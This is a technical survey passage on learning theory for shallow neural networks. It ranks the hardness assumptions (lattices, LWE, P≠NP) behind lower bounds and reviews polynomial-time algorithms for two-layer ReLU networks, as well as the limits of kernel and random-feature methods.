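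Anthropic reported no improvement in quantum or classical attacks on mainstream cryptosystems based on unstructured lattices, and some of its other findings strengthen the theoretical foundation for those systems. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for their security. For learning theory, this is the most important evidence, because Klivans and Sherstov, Song and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Tiegel, Vardi and Qian all use general lattices or plain LWE. The rounding problem in Chen and colleagues' theorem is also unstructured.

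Qian mentions one learning result that does rest on ring-LWE: Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram (2021) proved that, if ring-LWE is hard, polynomial-time quantum learners cannot learn constant-depth threshold networks on uniform inputs, even if they may query the label of any input. Anthropic's algorithm takes quasipolynomial time, so it does not refute an assumption about polynomial time, and the theorem still holds formally. But for the rings it covers, the algorithm is only slightly too slow to refute the assumption. Qian's construction shows that such networks are hard to learn if problems on general lattices are hard, but only for learners that receive classical random examples, not for learners that may choose queries.

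Tiegel's theorem and the stronger of Vardi's two assumptions are more vulnerable, because they require that no attack on LWE runs in time $2^{o(n)}$. An attack that reduced the exponent by a logarithmic factor would violate this requirement. CIRG mentions slightly subexponential classical attacks of this kind, built on OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm, but only against structured lattices. Translating plain LWE directly into 3-SAT doesn't help, because writing out multiplication by an unstructured matrix takes about $n^2$ variables. Vardi's weaker assumption could still hold for every $\beta<1$ even if an attack on LWE took time $2^{n/\sqrt{\log n}}$.

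### Simon's draft and the December announcement

Most of the lattice theorems for networks would lose their force if a quantum computer could solve general lattice problems in polynomial time. In August 2026, *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) claimed a result that would imply this. In the dihedral coset problem, an algorithm receives quantum states that each combine two possibilities, $(0,x)$ and $(1,x+s)$, where $x$ is random and the shift $s$ is always the same. Measuring a state directly reveals only $x$ or $x+s$, either of which is random on its own, so finding $s$ requires combining many states before measuring them. Oded Regev proved in 2004 that solving this problem efficiently would let a quantum computer find approximately shortest vectors in lattices.

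The claim has not held up, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), a running account of the dispute. On 15 August, Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry published a proof that the algorithm cannot work, so a better analysis cannot fix it. Each state comes with a random label, and the algorithm uses only about the top third of the label's digits. Any algorithm of this type that uses so little of the label, they proved, can detect the last bit of $s$ with an advantage of at most about $2^{-n/3}$, where $n$ is the number of bits in $s$. Simon's method therefore either fails or takes time at least about $2^{n/9}$. Simon added a note on this result to his paper on 7 October and posted a revision the next day, but Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry had not withdrawn their proof as of 11 October.

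If there were a correct, efficient quantum algorithm for these lattice problems, the theorems would no longer imply that learning is hard, because they only show that an efficient learner would yield such an algorithm. To still conclude that learning is hard, one would have to assume directly that LWE or CLWE is hard for classical computers.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers and do not affect the American post-quantum standards. Among the learning results, only Kearns and Valiant's might therefore be affected, because they rest on RSA and similar ciphers. Those results never covered quantum learners, since a large quantum computer would break RSA.

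### Ranking the assumptions

Each assumption behind these results implies $\mathrm{P}\neq\mathrm{NP}$, so if P equals NP, only the query bounds survive. But $\mathrm{P}\neq\mathrm{NP}$ is not known to imply that the lattice problems are hard. With the polynomial approximation factors that the learning theorems use, GapSVP lies in both NP and coNP, so it is almost certainly not NP-hard, and the evidence for its hardness is decades of failed attacks. Lattice problems do have one advantage, since an efficient algorithm for random instances would also solve the worst-case ones. Random $K$-SAT, local generators and the tensor conjecture have no such guarantee. The table orders the assumptions roughly from most to least secure.

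| Assumption | Learning results | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| none | statistical-query and correlational-query bounds | permanent, but only for restricted algorithms |
| $\mathrm{P}\neq\mathrm{NP}$ | fitting a small network: Blum and Rivest; Goel, Klivans and colleagues | open |
| $\mathrm{FPT}\neq\mathrm{W[1]}$ | fitting one ReLU neuron in high dimension: Froese and colleagues | open |
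| no polynomial-time algorithm for general lattices | Klivans and Sherstov; Song and colleagues; Li and colleagues; Qian | no known attack |
| no polynomial-time or slightly slower algorithm for LWR | Chen and colleagues | no known attack, but no full reduction from lattices |
| subexponential hardness of general lattices or LWE | Tiegel; Vardi | no known attack, but small speedups could refute the strongest versions |
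| random $K$-SAT; local generators | Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz; Daniely and Vardi | no known attack at the required sizes |
| tensor conjecture | Mondelli and Montanari | no known attack, but little study outside one line of work |
| RSA and similar ciphers | Kearns and Valiant | quantum computers would break it |
| ring-LWE | Arunachalam and colleagues | quasipolynomial quantum algorithm for some rings |
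| ETH and Gap-ETH | running-time bounds for fitting small networks | false; SH recovers many bounds in weaker form |
| the 2013 assumption on random constraints | Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz | false; later proofs recover the conclusions from other assumptions |

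## Which shallow networks have polynomial-time learning algorithms?

The preceding hardness proofs use networks whose hidden weight vectors are parallel or linearly dependent, whose output weights cancel one another, or whose weights are large enough to decode an adversary's inputs. Many networks lack these features, and polynomial-time algorithms exist for several families of two-layer networks that exclude one of them. Most of these algorithms are specially designed, and for some families researchers have proved that gradient descent on the squared loss cannot match them.

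### Independent weight vectors

Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar (2015), in *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity*, proposed training two-layer networks by tensor decomposition instead of gradient descent. With Gaussian inputs, certain averages of the labels depend only on the network's weights, and simultaneous diagonalisation then separates the neurons. Take the target

$$y=\max(x_1,0)-\max(0.6x_1+0.8x_2,\,0),$$

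with weight vectors $w_1=(1,0)$ and $w_2=(0.6,0.8)$ and output weights $a_1=1$ and $a_2=-1$. The degree-2 averages $\mathbb{E}[y(xx^\top-I)]$ equal $0.399\,M$, where $M=\sum_i a_iw_iw_i^\top$. Three averages of degree 4,

$$\mathbb{E}[y(x_1^4-6x_1^2+3)],\quad \mathbb{E}[y(x_1^3-3x_1)x_2],\quad \mathbb{E}[y(x_1^2-1)(x_2^2-1)],$$

divided by $-0.399$, are the entries of a second matrix $N=\sum_i a_i(w_{i1})^2w_iw_i^\top$, where $w_{i1}$ is the first coordinate of $w_i$. In the example,

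$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\-0.48&-0.64\end{pmatrix},\quad N=\begin{pmatrix}0.8704&-0.1728\\-0.1728&-0.2304\end{pmatrix},\quad NM^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.48\\0&0.36\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last matrix multiplies each $w_i$ by the square of its first coordinate, so its eigenvectors are the two neurons' weight vectors, $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.36. In higher dimensions, a random direction replaces the first coordinate.

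Averages of even degree are the same for $w_i$ and $-w_i$. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, the degree-1 average $\mathbb{E}[yx]=\tfrac12\sum_ia_iw_i$, here $(0.2,-0.4)$, determines the signs, because only one choice of signs gives this sum.

The number of examples needed grows with the inverse of the weight matrix's smallest singular value, which measures how close the weight vectors are to being linearly dependent. For two unit vectors at an angle of 0.001 radians, this singular value is about 0.0007.

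Offsets complicate the method. A neuron $\max(w_i\cdot x+b_i,0)$ contributes to the degree-4 tensor with a factor proportional to $b_i^2-1$, so a neuron with offset 1 disappears from it. To avoid this, Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (*Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations*, 2021) decompose tensors of several degrees. The factors are Hermite polynomials in $b_i$, and consecutive Hermite polynomials have no root in common, so every neuron appears in at least one tensor. A neuron with a very large positive offset is practically linear, and one with a very negative offset is almost never active. The algorithm does not try to recover these neurons, but fits their combined contribution with at most two extra neurons.

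These results do not show that ordinary gradient descent succeeds. Ge, Lee and Ma showed in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design* (2017) that minimizing the squared loss on Gaussian inputs amounts to solving several tensor decomposition problems at once. They designed a different loss in which every local minimum is global and gives the true weights, and proved that this property still holds with polynomially many samples. Local search on the new loss therefore recovers the network.

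### Positive output weights

Tensor decomposition fails when neurons are nearly parallel, but prediction need not be hard, because one neuron can approximate two that almost coincide. If all output weights are positive, the neurons also cannot cancel one another. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (2026) gives an algorithm for this class, on Gaussian inputs and without offsets, that runs in time polynomial in $d$, $k$ and $1/\varepsilon$. According to the paper, the best algorithms in 2020 took time $(k/\varepsilon)^{O(k^2)}$ and then $(k/\varepsilon)^{O(\log^2k)}$, up to polynomial factors. In 2025, Diakonikolas and Kane reached time polynomial in $d$ and $k$ but exponential in a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

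It starts from a tensor of high degree and a random vector $u$, and forms the matrix

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}a_i\,|w_i\cdot u|^{2p}\,w_iw_i^\top.$$

Suppose $u$ is twice as well aligned with $w_1$ as with any other neuron. With $p=10$ and equal output weights, the first term is $2^{20}$, or about a million, times larger than each of the others, so the matrix's top eigenvector is nearly parallel to $w_1$ even with a thousand neurons. Neurons close to $w_1$ don't spoil the estimate because they push the eigenvector in almost the same direction. A random $u$ is aligned this way with any given neuron (or cluster) with at least inverse-polynomial probability, so polynomially many tries produce a list that includes a rough estimate of every important neuron. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* uses complex random vectors because real ones would amplify the sampling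 error too much at high degree.

To refine an estimate $v$, the algorithm mostly keeps examples for which $v\cdot x$ is close to zero. These look like examples from a network whose weight vectors are the parts of the $w_i$ perpendicular to $v$, so running the same search on them finds the direction in which to correct $v$. Each round shrinks the largest error by a constant factor. A test discards estimates that are not close to any neuron, and pruning keeps at most $k$ vectors. After about $\log(k/\varepsilon)$ rounds, linear regression finds the output weights, giving a network with at most $2k$ ReLU neurons plus a linear function.

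Every step uses correlational queries, as gradient descent on the squared loss does, but the procedure was designed specifically for this problem. Because it relies on these queries, it cannot extend directly to networks with output weights of both signs, where the lower bounds for correlational learners apply.

### Few neurons

Without restrictions on signs or angles, the running time depends heavily on the number of neurons $k$. *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2020) gave an algorithm for Gaussian inputs and ReLU networks of any depth without offsets, with running time quadratic in $d$. The algorithm searches for the subspace $V$ spanned by the first layer's weight vectors, which has dimension at most $k$. A network without offsets outputs 0 at the origin, so if its slope is at most $\Lambda$, then $|y|$ is at most $\Lambda$ times the length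 of $x$'s projection onto $V$. The learner keeps only examples with $|y|>\Lambda\sqrt{2k}$, so the squared length of every remaining projection is above $2k$, compared with an average of at most $k$ before filtering. The variance in directions perpendicular to $V$ is still 1, so some direction inside $V$ has a larger variance, and principal component analysis finds it. The algorithm then looks for the remaining directions and finishes with a search over networks on $V$.

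Selecting examples by the size of the label is not a correlational query, so the lower bounds for gradient descent on the squared loss do not apply. The hard networks of Goel, Gollakota and colleagues are among those the algorithm learns, in time $g(k)\cdot\mathrm{poly}(d)$ for some function $g$. However, $g$ is enormous. If the product of the layers' norms is bounded, the running time is

$$d^2\cdot\exp\!\big(O(k^3S^2/\varepsilon^2+kS^3)\big),$$

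up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of hidden neurons. For a two-layer network with three neurons and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the exponent is already about 24,000 if the hidden constant is 1.

Chen, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, gave the first algorithm that is polynomial in both $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ for every constant $k$. The difficulty is again nearly parallel neurons. Merging neurons closer than some distance $\gamma$ changes the tensor by more than a decomposition can tolerate when the remaining neurons are only $\gamma$ apart. So the algorithm looks for a neuron and a scale at which every other neuron is either much closer to it or much farther away. It learns such neurons, subtracts their contribution and repeats these steps in stages. Its running time is $(d/\varepsilon)^{h(k)}$ with $h(k)=k^{O(\log^2k)}$. *A faster and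 simpler algorithm for learning shallow networks* (2023) showed that one stage is enough and reduced the exponent to $O(k^2)$.

Diakonikolas and Kane (2023), in *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials*, reduced the exponent to $O(k)$. They find a subspace outside which the network's tensors up to degree $O(k)$ are small, and then fit a polynomial on that subspace. The proof must show that the tensors of higher degree are small too. A version with ordinary numbers shows why. Let $M_t=a_1z_1^t+a_2z_2^t$ with $|z_1|,|z_2|\le1$. Then

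$$M_2=(z_1+z_2)M_1-z_1z_2M_0,$$

and the same relation gives each later term from the two before it. If $M_0$ and $M_1$ are tiny, the later terms can grow only slowly. With $k$ neurons, the first $k$ terms control the rest.

The table compares these algorithms at a fixed error.

| Algorithm | Output weights | Running time | $k=3$ | $k=\sqrt d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Klivans and Meka | any sign | $d^2\cdot2^{\mathrm{poly}(k)}$ | quadratic, with a huge constant | exponential in a power of $d$ |
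| Chen, Dou and colleagues | any sign | $d^{\,k^{O(\log^2k)}}$ | polynomial | more than exponential |
| *A faster and simpler algorithm* | any sign | $(dk)^{O(k^2)}$ | polynomial | $d^{O(d)}$ |
| Diakonikolas and Kane | any sign | $(dk)^{O(k)}$ | polynomial | $d^{O(\sqrt d)}$ |
| *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs* | positive | $\mathrm{poly}(d,k)$ | polynomial | polynomial |

For $d=10{,}000$, a running time of exactly $d^k$ would mean $10^{12}$ steps with $k=3$ neurons and $10^{400}$ with $k=\sqrt d=100$. Under lattice-based assumptions, networks with offsets and slightly noisy labels are hard to learn when the number of neurons is any fixed positive power of $d$, so an algorithm polynomial in $k$ would have to rely on the network having no offsets or the labels having no noise. Correlational learners need time $d^{\Omega(k)}$, so Diakonikolas and Kane's exponent is close to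 the best they can achieve.

Some algorithms have guarantees that depend on the number of directions the first-layer weights span, not on the number of neurons. The algorithm in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for Robustly Learning Real-valued Multi-index Models* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) learns every ReLU network without bias terms whose first-layer weights span $K$ dimensions and whose slope is at most $L$. It uses $d^2\,2^{O(K^3L^2/\varepsilon^2)}$ examples and time polynomial in that number. For fixed $K$ and $L$, these bounds do not grow with the number of neurons, but their dependence on $\varepsilon$ is still exponential.

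All of these algorithms assume Gaussian inputs. For arbitrary inputs, *Learning Two Layer Rectified Neural Networks in Polynomial Time* (Bakshi, Jayaram and Woodruff, 2018) gives an algorithm that recovers a network with $k$ neurons exactly from $n$ examples in time $n^{O(k)}$ if the matrix of all labels has rank $k$. This requires at least as many outputs as neurons, so the result does not cover networks with a single output.

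### Small weights, any inputs

Zhang, Lee and Jordan (2015), in *ℓ1-regularized Neural Networks are Improperly Learnable in Polynomial Time*, limit the size of the weights but not the number of neurons. In the two-layer case, each hidden weight vector has length at most $L$ and the absolute values of the output weights sum to at most $L$. The inputs may have any distribution on vectors of length at most 1, and the labels may be arbitrary. The learner's loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of the best network within these weight limits.

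If the activation has a power series $\sigma(t)=\sum_j\beta_jt^j$, a neuron is a linear function of the infinite list of all monomials in $x$. A learner can do linear regression on this list without writing it down, because it needs only inner products between the lists for two inputs. With suitable scaling, these are

$$\frac{1}{2-x\cdot x'}=\sum_{j\ge0}2^{-(j+1)}(x\cdot x')^j.$$

This is a *kernel method*, that is, linear regression on features fixed before the data are seen. The optimisation problem is convex. The number of examples grows like $B^2/\varepsilon^2$, where

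$$B=L\sqrt{\sum_j2^{j+1}\beta_j^2L^{2j}}$$

bounds the length of the coefficient vector that represents the network. With the activation $t^2$ and $L=3$, $B$ is about 76 and $B^2$ about 5,800. For a smooth sigmoid built from the Gaussian error function, Zhang and colleagues' bound on $B$ is about $10^{27}$, so $B^2$ is about $10^{54}$. The bound grows roughly like $e^{2\pi L^2}$.

If the lattice problems behind Klivans and Sherstov's theorem are hard, no algorithm for sigmoid-like or ReLU-like activations can run in time polynomial in $L$. A sigmoid neuron with large weights is nearly a threshold neuron, and the intersections of halfspaces in their theorem need only weights of polynomial size. An algorithm with running time polynomial in $L$ would therefore learn these intersections in polynomial time. This does not rule out a growth rate between polynomial and exponential.

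The condition on input length also matters, because the bound becomes exponential in $d$ for a network with unit weights on Gaussian inputs. Such inputs have length about $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions. Rescaling them to length 1 without changing the network's output means multiplying the hidden weights by $\sqrt d$, which gives $L=\sqrt d$.

*Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time* (Goel and Klivans, 2017) gives an algorithm, Alphatron, for two-layer networks of sigmoids with $L=1$ for the hidden weights, whose output passes through one more known increasing function $u$. For any input distribution on the unit ball, Alphatron learns these networks in time polynomial in the dimension, the number of neurons, $1/\varepsilon$ and the steepness of $u$. The labels may be noisy, as long as their average at each input equals the network's output. Alphatron keeps one coefficient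 $\alpha_i$ per training example, predicts $h(x)=u\big(\sum_i\alpha_iK(x,x_i)\big)$ with a kernel $K$, and repeatedly adds a multiple of the error $y_i-h(x_i)$ to $\alpha_i$. The method works for sigmoids because a low-degree polynomial approximates them well on $[-1,1]$, whereas approximating a ReLU within $\varepsilon$ needs degree proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.

Both methods replace the network with fixed features. Gradient descent on extremely wide networks can also have guarantees of this kind. Awasthi and colleagues cite a series of proofs that, in this setting, gradient descent learns targets that the network's associated kernel approximates well.

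### A single neuron with clean or randomly noisy labels

Without the kernel, Alphatron's update becomes an older algorithm, the GLMtron, which learns one neuron. Suppose $y=u(w^*\cdot x)$, where $u$ is known and increasing with slope at most 1, and inputs have length at most 1. The GLMtron repeats the step

$$w\;\leftarrow\;w+\mathbb{E}\big[(y-u(w\cdot x))\,x\big].$$

Let $e=u(w^*\cdot x)-u(w\cdot x)$ be the current error on an input. Because $u$ is increasing with slope at most 1, $e\,(w^*-w)\cdot x$ is at least $e^2$. Expanding $\|w-w^*\|^2$ after an update then shows that each step lowers it by at least $\mathbb{E}[e^2]$, the squared loss. If $w$ starts at 0 and $w^*$ has length 1, the loss can stay above 0.01 for at most 100 steps. Mean-zero label noise does not change the average update, so with enough samples the same argument covers noisy labels. The argument does not depend on the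 input distribution.

Gradient descent on the squared loss multiplies each term of the step by the slope $u'(w\cdot x)$, which can be close to zero where the error is large. Goel and Klivans mention that for a single sigmoid, this loss can have exponentially many bad local minima. The GLMtron avoids them by leaving out the slope, which makes its step gradient descent on a different, convex loss.

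The guarantee depends on $u$ being increasing, so it does not cover the periodic neurons behind the lattice-based hardness results.

### A single neuron with adversarial labels

If an adversary may change the labels, the learner can only aim to match the best neuron, whose loss is called OPT. For arbitrary inputs, coming within $\varepsilon$ of OPT with a ReLU is as hard as learning sparse parities with noise, according to Goel and Klivans. *Time/Accuracy Tradeoffs for Learning a ReLU with respect to Gaussian Marginals* (2019) gave evidence that this is still hard for Gaussian inputs, and presented the first nontrivial approximation algorithm. Later work aims for a constant multiple of OPT, and minimising a convex substitute for the loss achieves this for a ReLU without an offset.

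*Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* (Guo and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) shows that gradient descent on the squared loss can fail when the neuron has an offset. Suppose the best neuron is $\max(x_1-4,0)$, which is active on about 3 inputs in 100,000. Predicting 0 everywhere gives a loss of about $3.1\times10^{-6}$. If an adversary raises the label from 0 to 0.00025 on every input with $x_1<0$, this adds a loss of $3.1\times10^{-8}$, or 1% of that. But the neuron's correlation with $x_1$ is $+3.2\times10^{-5}$, and the adversary's change adds about $-10^{-4}$, so the total correlation is negative. Squared loss shrinks quadratically with the size of a label and correlation only linearly, so tiny changes spread over many inputs can outweigh a neuron that is rarely active.

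Guo and Vijayaraghavan proved that no efficient correlational algorithm achieves error within a constant factor of OPT for ReLUs with arbitrary offsets. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that does. It discards all data points with small labels, which removes the adversary's changes in this example, and finds a starting direction by principal component analysis on the rest. A reweighted form of gradient descent then improves that direction.

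Work from 2025 extended the constant-factor guarantee to other activations on Gaussian inputs. *Robustly Learning Monotone Generalized Linear Models via Data Augmentation* (2025) covers known increasing activations. *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2025) does not require the activation to be known and allows it to have jumps, as a threshold neuron does. Its algorithm makes updates in a direction designed for the problem instead of following a gradient.

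### Several neurons with adversarial labels

The guarantees are weaker for networks with more than one neuron. For networks with positive output weights and Gaussian inputs, Zheng proves that an algorithm with running time polynomial in all parameters achieves an excess loss over unavoidable label noise of at most about $k^3$ times that of the best network with $k$ neurons, up to logarithmic factors and an added $\varepsilon$. With ten neurons, the factor is above 1,000.

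Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues give an algorithm that competes with the best function itself but takes longer to run. It learns *multi-index models*, functions that depend on the input only through $K$ unknown directions, and finds these directions one at a time. At each stage, it keeps the examples whose labels lie in a narrow interval and whose components along the directions already found lie in a small region, then checks whether the rest of the input still looks Gaussian. If the average of some polynomial of degree at most $m$ differs from its Gaussian value, this reveals a new direction. If such a difference exists whenever directions are missing, the algorithm takes time $d^{O(m)}2^{\mathrm{poly}(K/\varepsilon)}$. If none exists at some stage, any SQ algorithm needs time about $d^{\Omega(m)}$, so the dependence on $d$ is nearly optimal among SQ algorithms. *Robust Learning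 of Multi-index Models via Iterative Subspace Approximation* (2025) uses the same strategy for classification.

In late 2026, two papers weakened the assumption that the inputs are Gaussian. *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (2026) replaces the Gaussian with log-concave distributions. Polynomial regression, the general-purpose alternative, reaches the best possible error under these distributions but takes time $d^{2^{\mathrm{poly}(1/\varepsilon)}}$. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) gives a quasipolynomial approximation scheme for a broad class of multi-index classifiers whenever the input distribution is smooth relative to a Gaussian. The scheme learns a weak hypothesis from the labelled data and strengthens it by boosting.

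## What do two-layer networks learn beyond methods with fixed features?

A kernel method uses features fixed before it is given any data, and we can precisely describe the class of functions it learns. A two-layer network can adjust its features during training, and it can represent a much larger class. The class it learns with polynomial-time training lies between these two. Nobody has described that class, but we can explain why it differs from both of the others.

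### Two norms

Doubling a ReLU neuron's weight vector doubles its output, so we can give every weight vector length 1 and put the scale into the output weights. (An offset is the weight on an extra input that always equals 1.) A two-layer network of any width, even infinite, is then a weighted total of neurons over all directions,

$$f(x)=\int\sigma(w\cdot x)\,d\nu(w),$$

where $\nu$ assigns positive or negative weight to each direction $w$. For a finite network, $\nu$ puts weight $a_i$ on $w_i$.

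The *bounded-norm class* measures a function by the total absolute weight it needs, $\|f\|_1=\min_\nu\int d|\nu|$, which for a network with $k$ neurons is at most $\sum_i|a_i|$. The kernel norm instead fixes a distribution $\pi$ of directions in advance, usually the uniform one, and spreads the weight over it:

$$f(x)=\int a(w)\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\,d\pi(w),\qquad \|f\|_2=\min_a\Big(\int a(w)^2\,d\pi(w)\Big)^{1/2}.$$

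The average of $|a|$ never exceeds the square root of the average of $a^2$, so $\|f\|_1\le\|f\|_2$, and every function with a small kernel norm also has a small bounded norm.

The two norms can agree. The length of $x$, for example, is a sum of neurons over all directions with equal weight, and both of its norms are about $2.5\sqrt d$. A single neuron, by contrast, has a bounded norm of at most 1 but an infinite kernel norm, because all its weight is on one direction, which has probability zero under $\pi$. Spreading the weight over nearby directions still gives a large kernel norm in high dimensions, because so few directions are nearby. For $d=100$, only one random direction in 19 million lies within 60 degrees of a given one, and spreading the weight over that region gives a kernel norm of about 4,400.

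Bounded-norm functions need few neurons. If $\|f\|_1=Q$, we can draw $m$ neurons at random with probabilities proportional to $|\nu|$ and average them, giving each the output weight $Q$ or $-Q$. On inputs of length at most 1, each draw has size at most $Q$, so the average has an expected squared error of at most

$$\frac{Q^2}{m}.$$

With $Q=5$, 2,500 neurons are enough to reach a squared error of 0.01 in any dimension. By contrast, E, Ma and colleagues (2020) note in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* that polynomials or piecewise polynomials need around $10^d$ parameters to approximate a general function with one derivative to within 0.1.

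Andrew Barron proved the $1/m$ rate in 1993 for functions whose Fourier transforms decay fast enough. The rate does not depend on the dimension, but the constant $Q$ can. According to E and colleagues, the number of derivatives a function needs to guarantee a finite norm grows like $d/2$, and some simple functions have no finite norm. One is the distance from $x$ to the surface of a sphere. This function has a kink along that curved surface, while ReLU neurons bend only along flat ones.

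### When a network behaves like a kernel method

A network can behave like a kernel method during training. Suppose we multiply the output of a network with $m$ neurons by $1/\sqrt m$ and let $m$ grow. Each weight then has to move very little to fit the data, and the network stays close to its linear approximation around the initial weights. This linear model's features are the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, and its kernel is called the *neural tangent kernel*.

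In *Deep learning* (2021), Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin study networks with a smooth activation and Gaussian inputs. They show that with $n$ examples and well over $n^2$ weights, gradient descent with infinitesimal steps drives the training loss to zero exponentially fast. For 10,000 examples, that means well over 100 million weights. With still more neurons, the trained network also makes nearly the same predictions as the linear model.

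The tangent kernel's class is not entirely contained in the bounded-norm class. With ReLU neurons, the kernel's features jump where a neuron switches on, so its class includes some functions with infinite slope at a point, whereas every bounded-norm ReLU function has bounded slope. The two classes still overlap enough that the limits below apply to both kinds of fixed features.

In an experiment by E and colleagues, a network's width determined whether it improved on the fixed-feature model. The target was a single ReLU neuron in 19 dimensions, with 200 training examples. A network with 2,000 neurons followed the fixed-feature model throughout training and predicted no better. A network with 30 neurons followed it only at first. Then most of its output weights shrank towards zero, a few neurons came to dominate the output, and the test error fell further.

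### What fixed features miss

The kernels that come from random initial weights depend only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, so they treat all directions alike. Ghorbani and colleagues showed how this limits learning. Suppose the inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, which is close to Gaussian, and the target is any function with finite variance. If the number of examples $n$ is well above $d^\ell$ and well below $d^{\ell+1}$, kernel regression learns only the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree at most $\ell$. There are about $d^\ell/\ell!$ independent polynomials of degree $\ell$, and the kernel gives them all equal weight, so it needs roughly one example for each. Bartlett and colleagues give the version for a network with $m$ random, untrained hidden neurons, where the smaller of $m$ and $n$ plays the role of the number of examples.

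A single ReLU neuron with $d=100$ has only 100 unknown weights, but the kernel needs far more than 100 examples to learn it accurately. With $100^{2.5}=100{,}000$ examples, the kernel learns everything up to degree 2 and misses 2.3% of the neuron's average square. The neuron has no degree-3 part, so the next part to learn is degree 4. That takes on the order of $100^4$, or 100 million, examples and still leaves 0.9% unlearned.

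For any fixed accuracy, the number of examples the kernel needs is still polynomial in $d$. But the part of the neuron's average square that comes from terms above degree $D$ shrinks only like $D^{-3/2}$, so a relative error of $\varepsilon$ requires a degree of about $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$, and the number of examples grows like $d$ to that power. The number of examples is therefore not polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ together.

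Yehudai and Shamir proved in 2019 that this limitation applies to every choice of random features. On Gaussian inputs, some single ReLU neurons, with weights and offset polynomial in $d$, can be approximated within a small constant error by a combination of random features only if the number of features or the size of their coefficients is exponential in $d$. This fits the calculation above, because a constant error on a neuron with a very long weight vector is a tiny relative error. Their proof uses Shamir's periodic functions, which have an exponentially small correlation with any fixed feature and are therefore hard for random features to approximate. A sum of polynomially many ReLU neurons can compute such a function, so at least one of those neurons must also be hard to approximate.

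Another gap grows with depth instead of dimension. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) studies functions on a circle. The tent map rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it $L$ times in a row gives a sawtooth with $2^{L-1}$ teeth, which a network with $L$ layers of two neurons computes exactly. The tangent kernel penalizes high frequencies regardless of the network's depth, so it needs a number of examples exponential in $L$. The best possible method, given unlimited computing time, needs a number polynomial in $L$.

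Ganguli and Constantinescu say the kernel needs $4^L$ examples, which looks too high. On a circle, this kernel does little more than interpolate between neighbouring examples, so a modest number per tooth, or about $2^L$ in all, should be enough. The gap is exponential either way, but that doesn't mean networks learn the sawtooth. When they tried to train networks on it, every run with $L$ of about 5 or more ended at a loss of about $1/12$, the same as the trivial predictor's.

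A trained two-layer network can learn some functions from far fewer examples than the tangent kernel needs. In one experiment, the target was the parity of four unknown coordinates out of 30, and both methods had 10,000 examples. The tangent kernel had a test loss of 1.01, no better than predicting a constant, while a two-layer ReLU network with 512 neurons reached $3\times10^{-7}$. The kernel would have needed on the order of $30^4=810{,}000$ examples.

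### Hard to learn and hard to approximate

Fixed features and gradient descent both fail on parities on all $d$ coordinates. *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) attributes both failures to one quantity, the variance $V$ of the class. For a class of $\pm1$ functions, $V$ is the largest average squared correlation that any bounded function $\phi$ of the input has with a random member of the class. For parities, $V=2^{-d}$.

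A small $V$ means that no correlational query distinguishes many targets, which is the argument that defeats gradient descent. It also limits fixed features. Suppose a predictor is a combination $h=\sum_iu_i\Psi_i$ of $N$ features with values between $-1$ and $1$, and the vector $u$ has length at most $B$. The correlation of $h$ with a random target is on average at most $B\sqrt{NV}$, so the average squared loss is at least

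$$1-2B\sqrt{NV}.$$

With $d=100$, a million features and $B$ equal to a million, even the best possible coefficients leave the loss within $2\times10^{-6}$ of the trivial predictor's. Neither more data nor more computing time would help.

The same bound also shows that two-layer networks cannot approximate some functions. One example is a parity over coordinates of $x$ that a second input $z$ selects. In a two-layer network, $z$ can only shift each neuron's offset. So for every $z$, the network combines the same neurons in $x$, each at one of a limited number of offsets. These form a small set of fixed features, which cannot approximate most parities. A two-layer network of polynomial size with polynomial weights therefore cannot approximate the function.

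A class with large variance can still be hard to learn with fixed features. Many ReLU neurons correlate noticeably with any given input coordinate, so the class of ReLU neurons has variance about $1/d$. Fixed features can learn the linear part of a neuron, but the higher-degree parts remain hard.

### The bounded-norm class is too large

If data were the only constraint, bounded-norm functions would be easy to learn. E and colleagues give a bound on how well functions of norm at most $Q$ can fit $n$ random signs, a standard measure of how many examples a class needs. With inputs in the unit cube and weight vectors measured by the sum of their absolute entries, the bound is

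$$2Q\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}{n}}.$$

For $Q=5$ and $d=1000$, it falls to 0.1 at about 152,000 examples. For a million dimensions, it takes only about twice as many.

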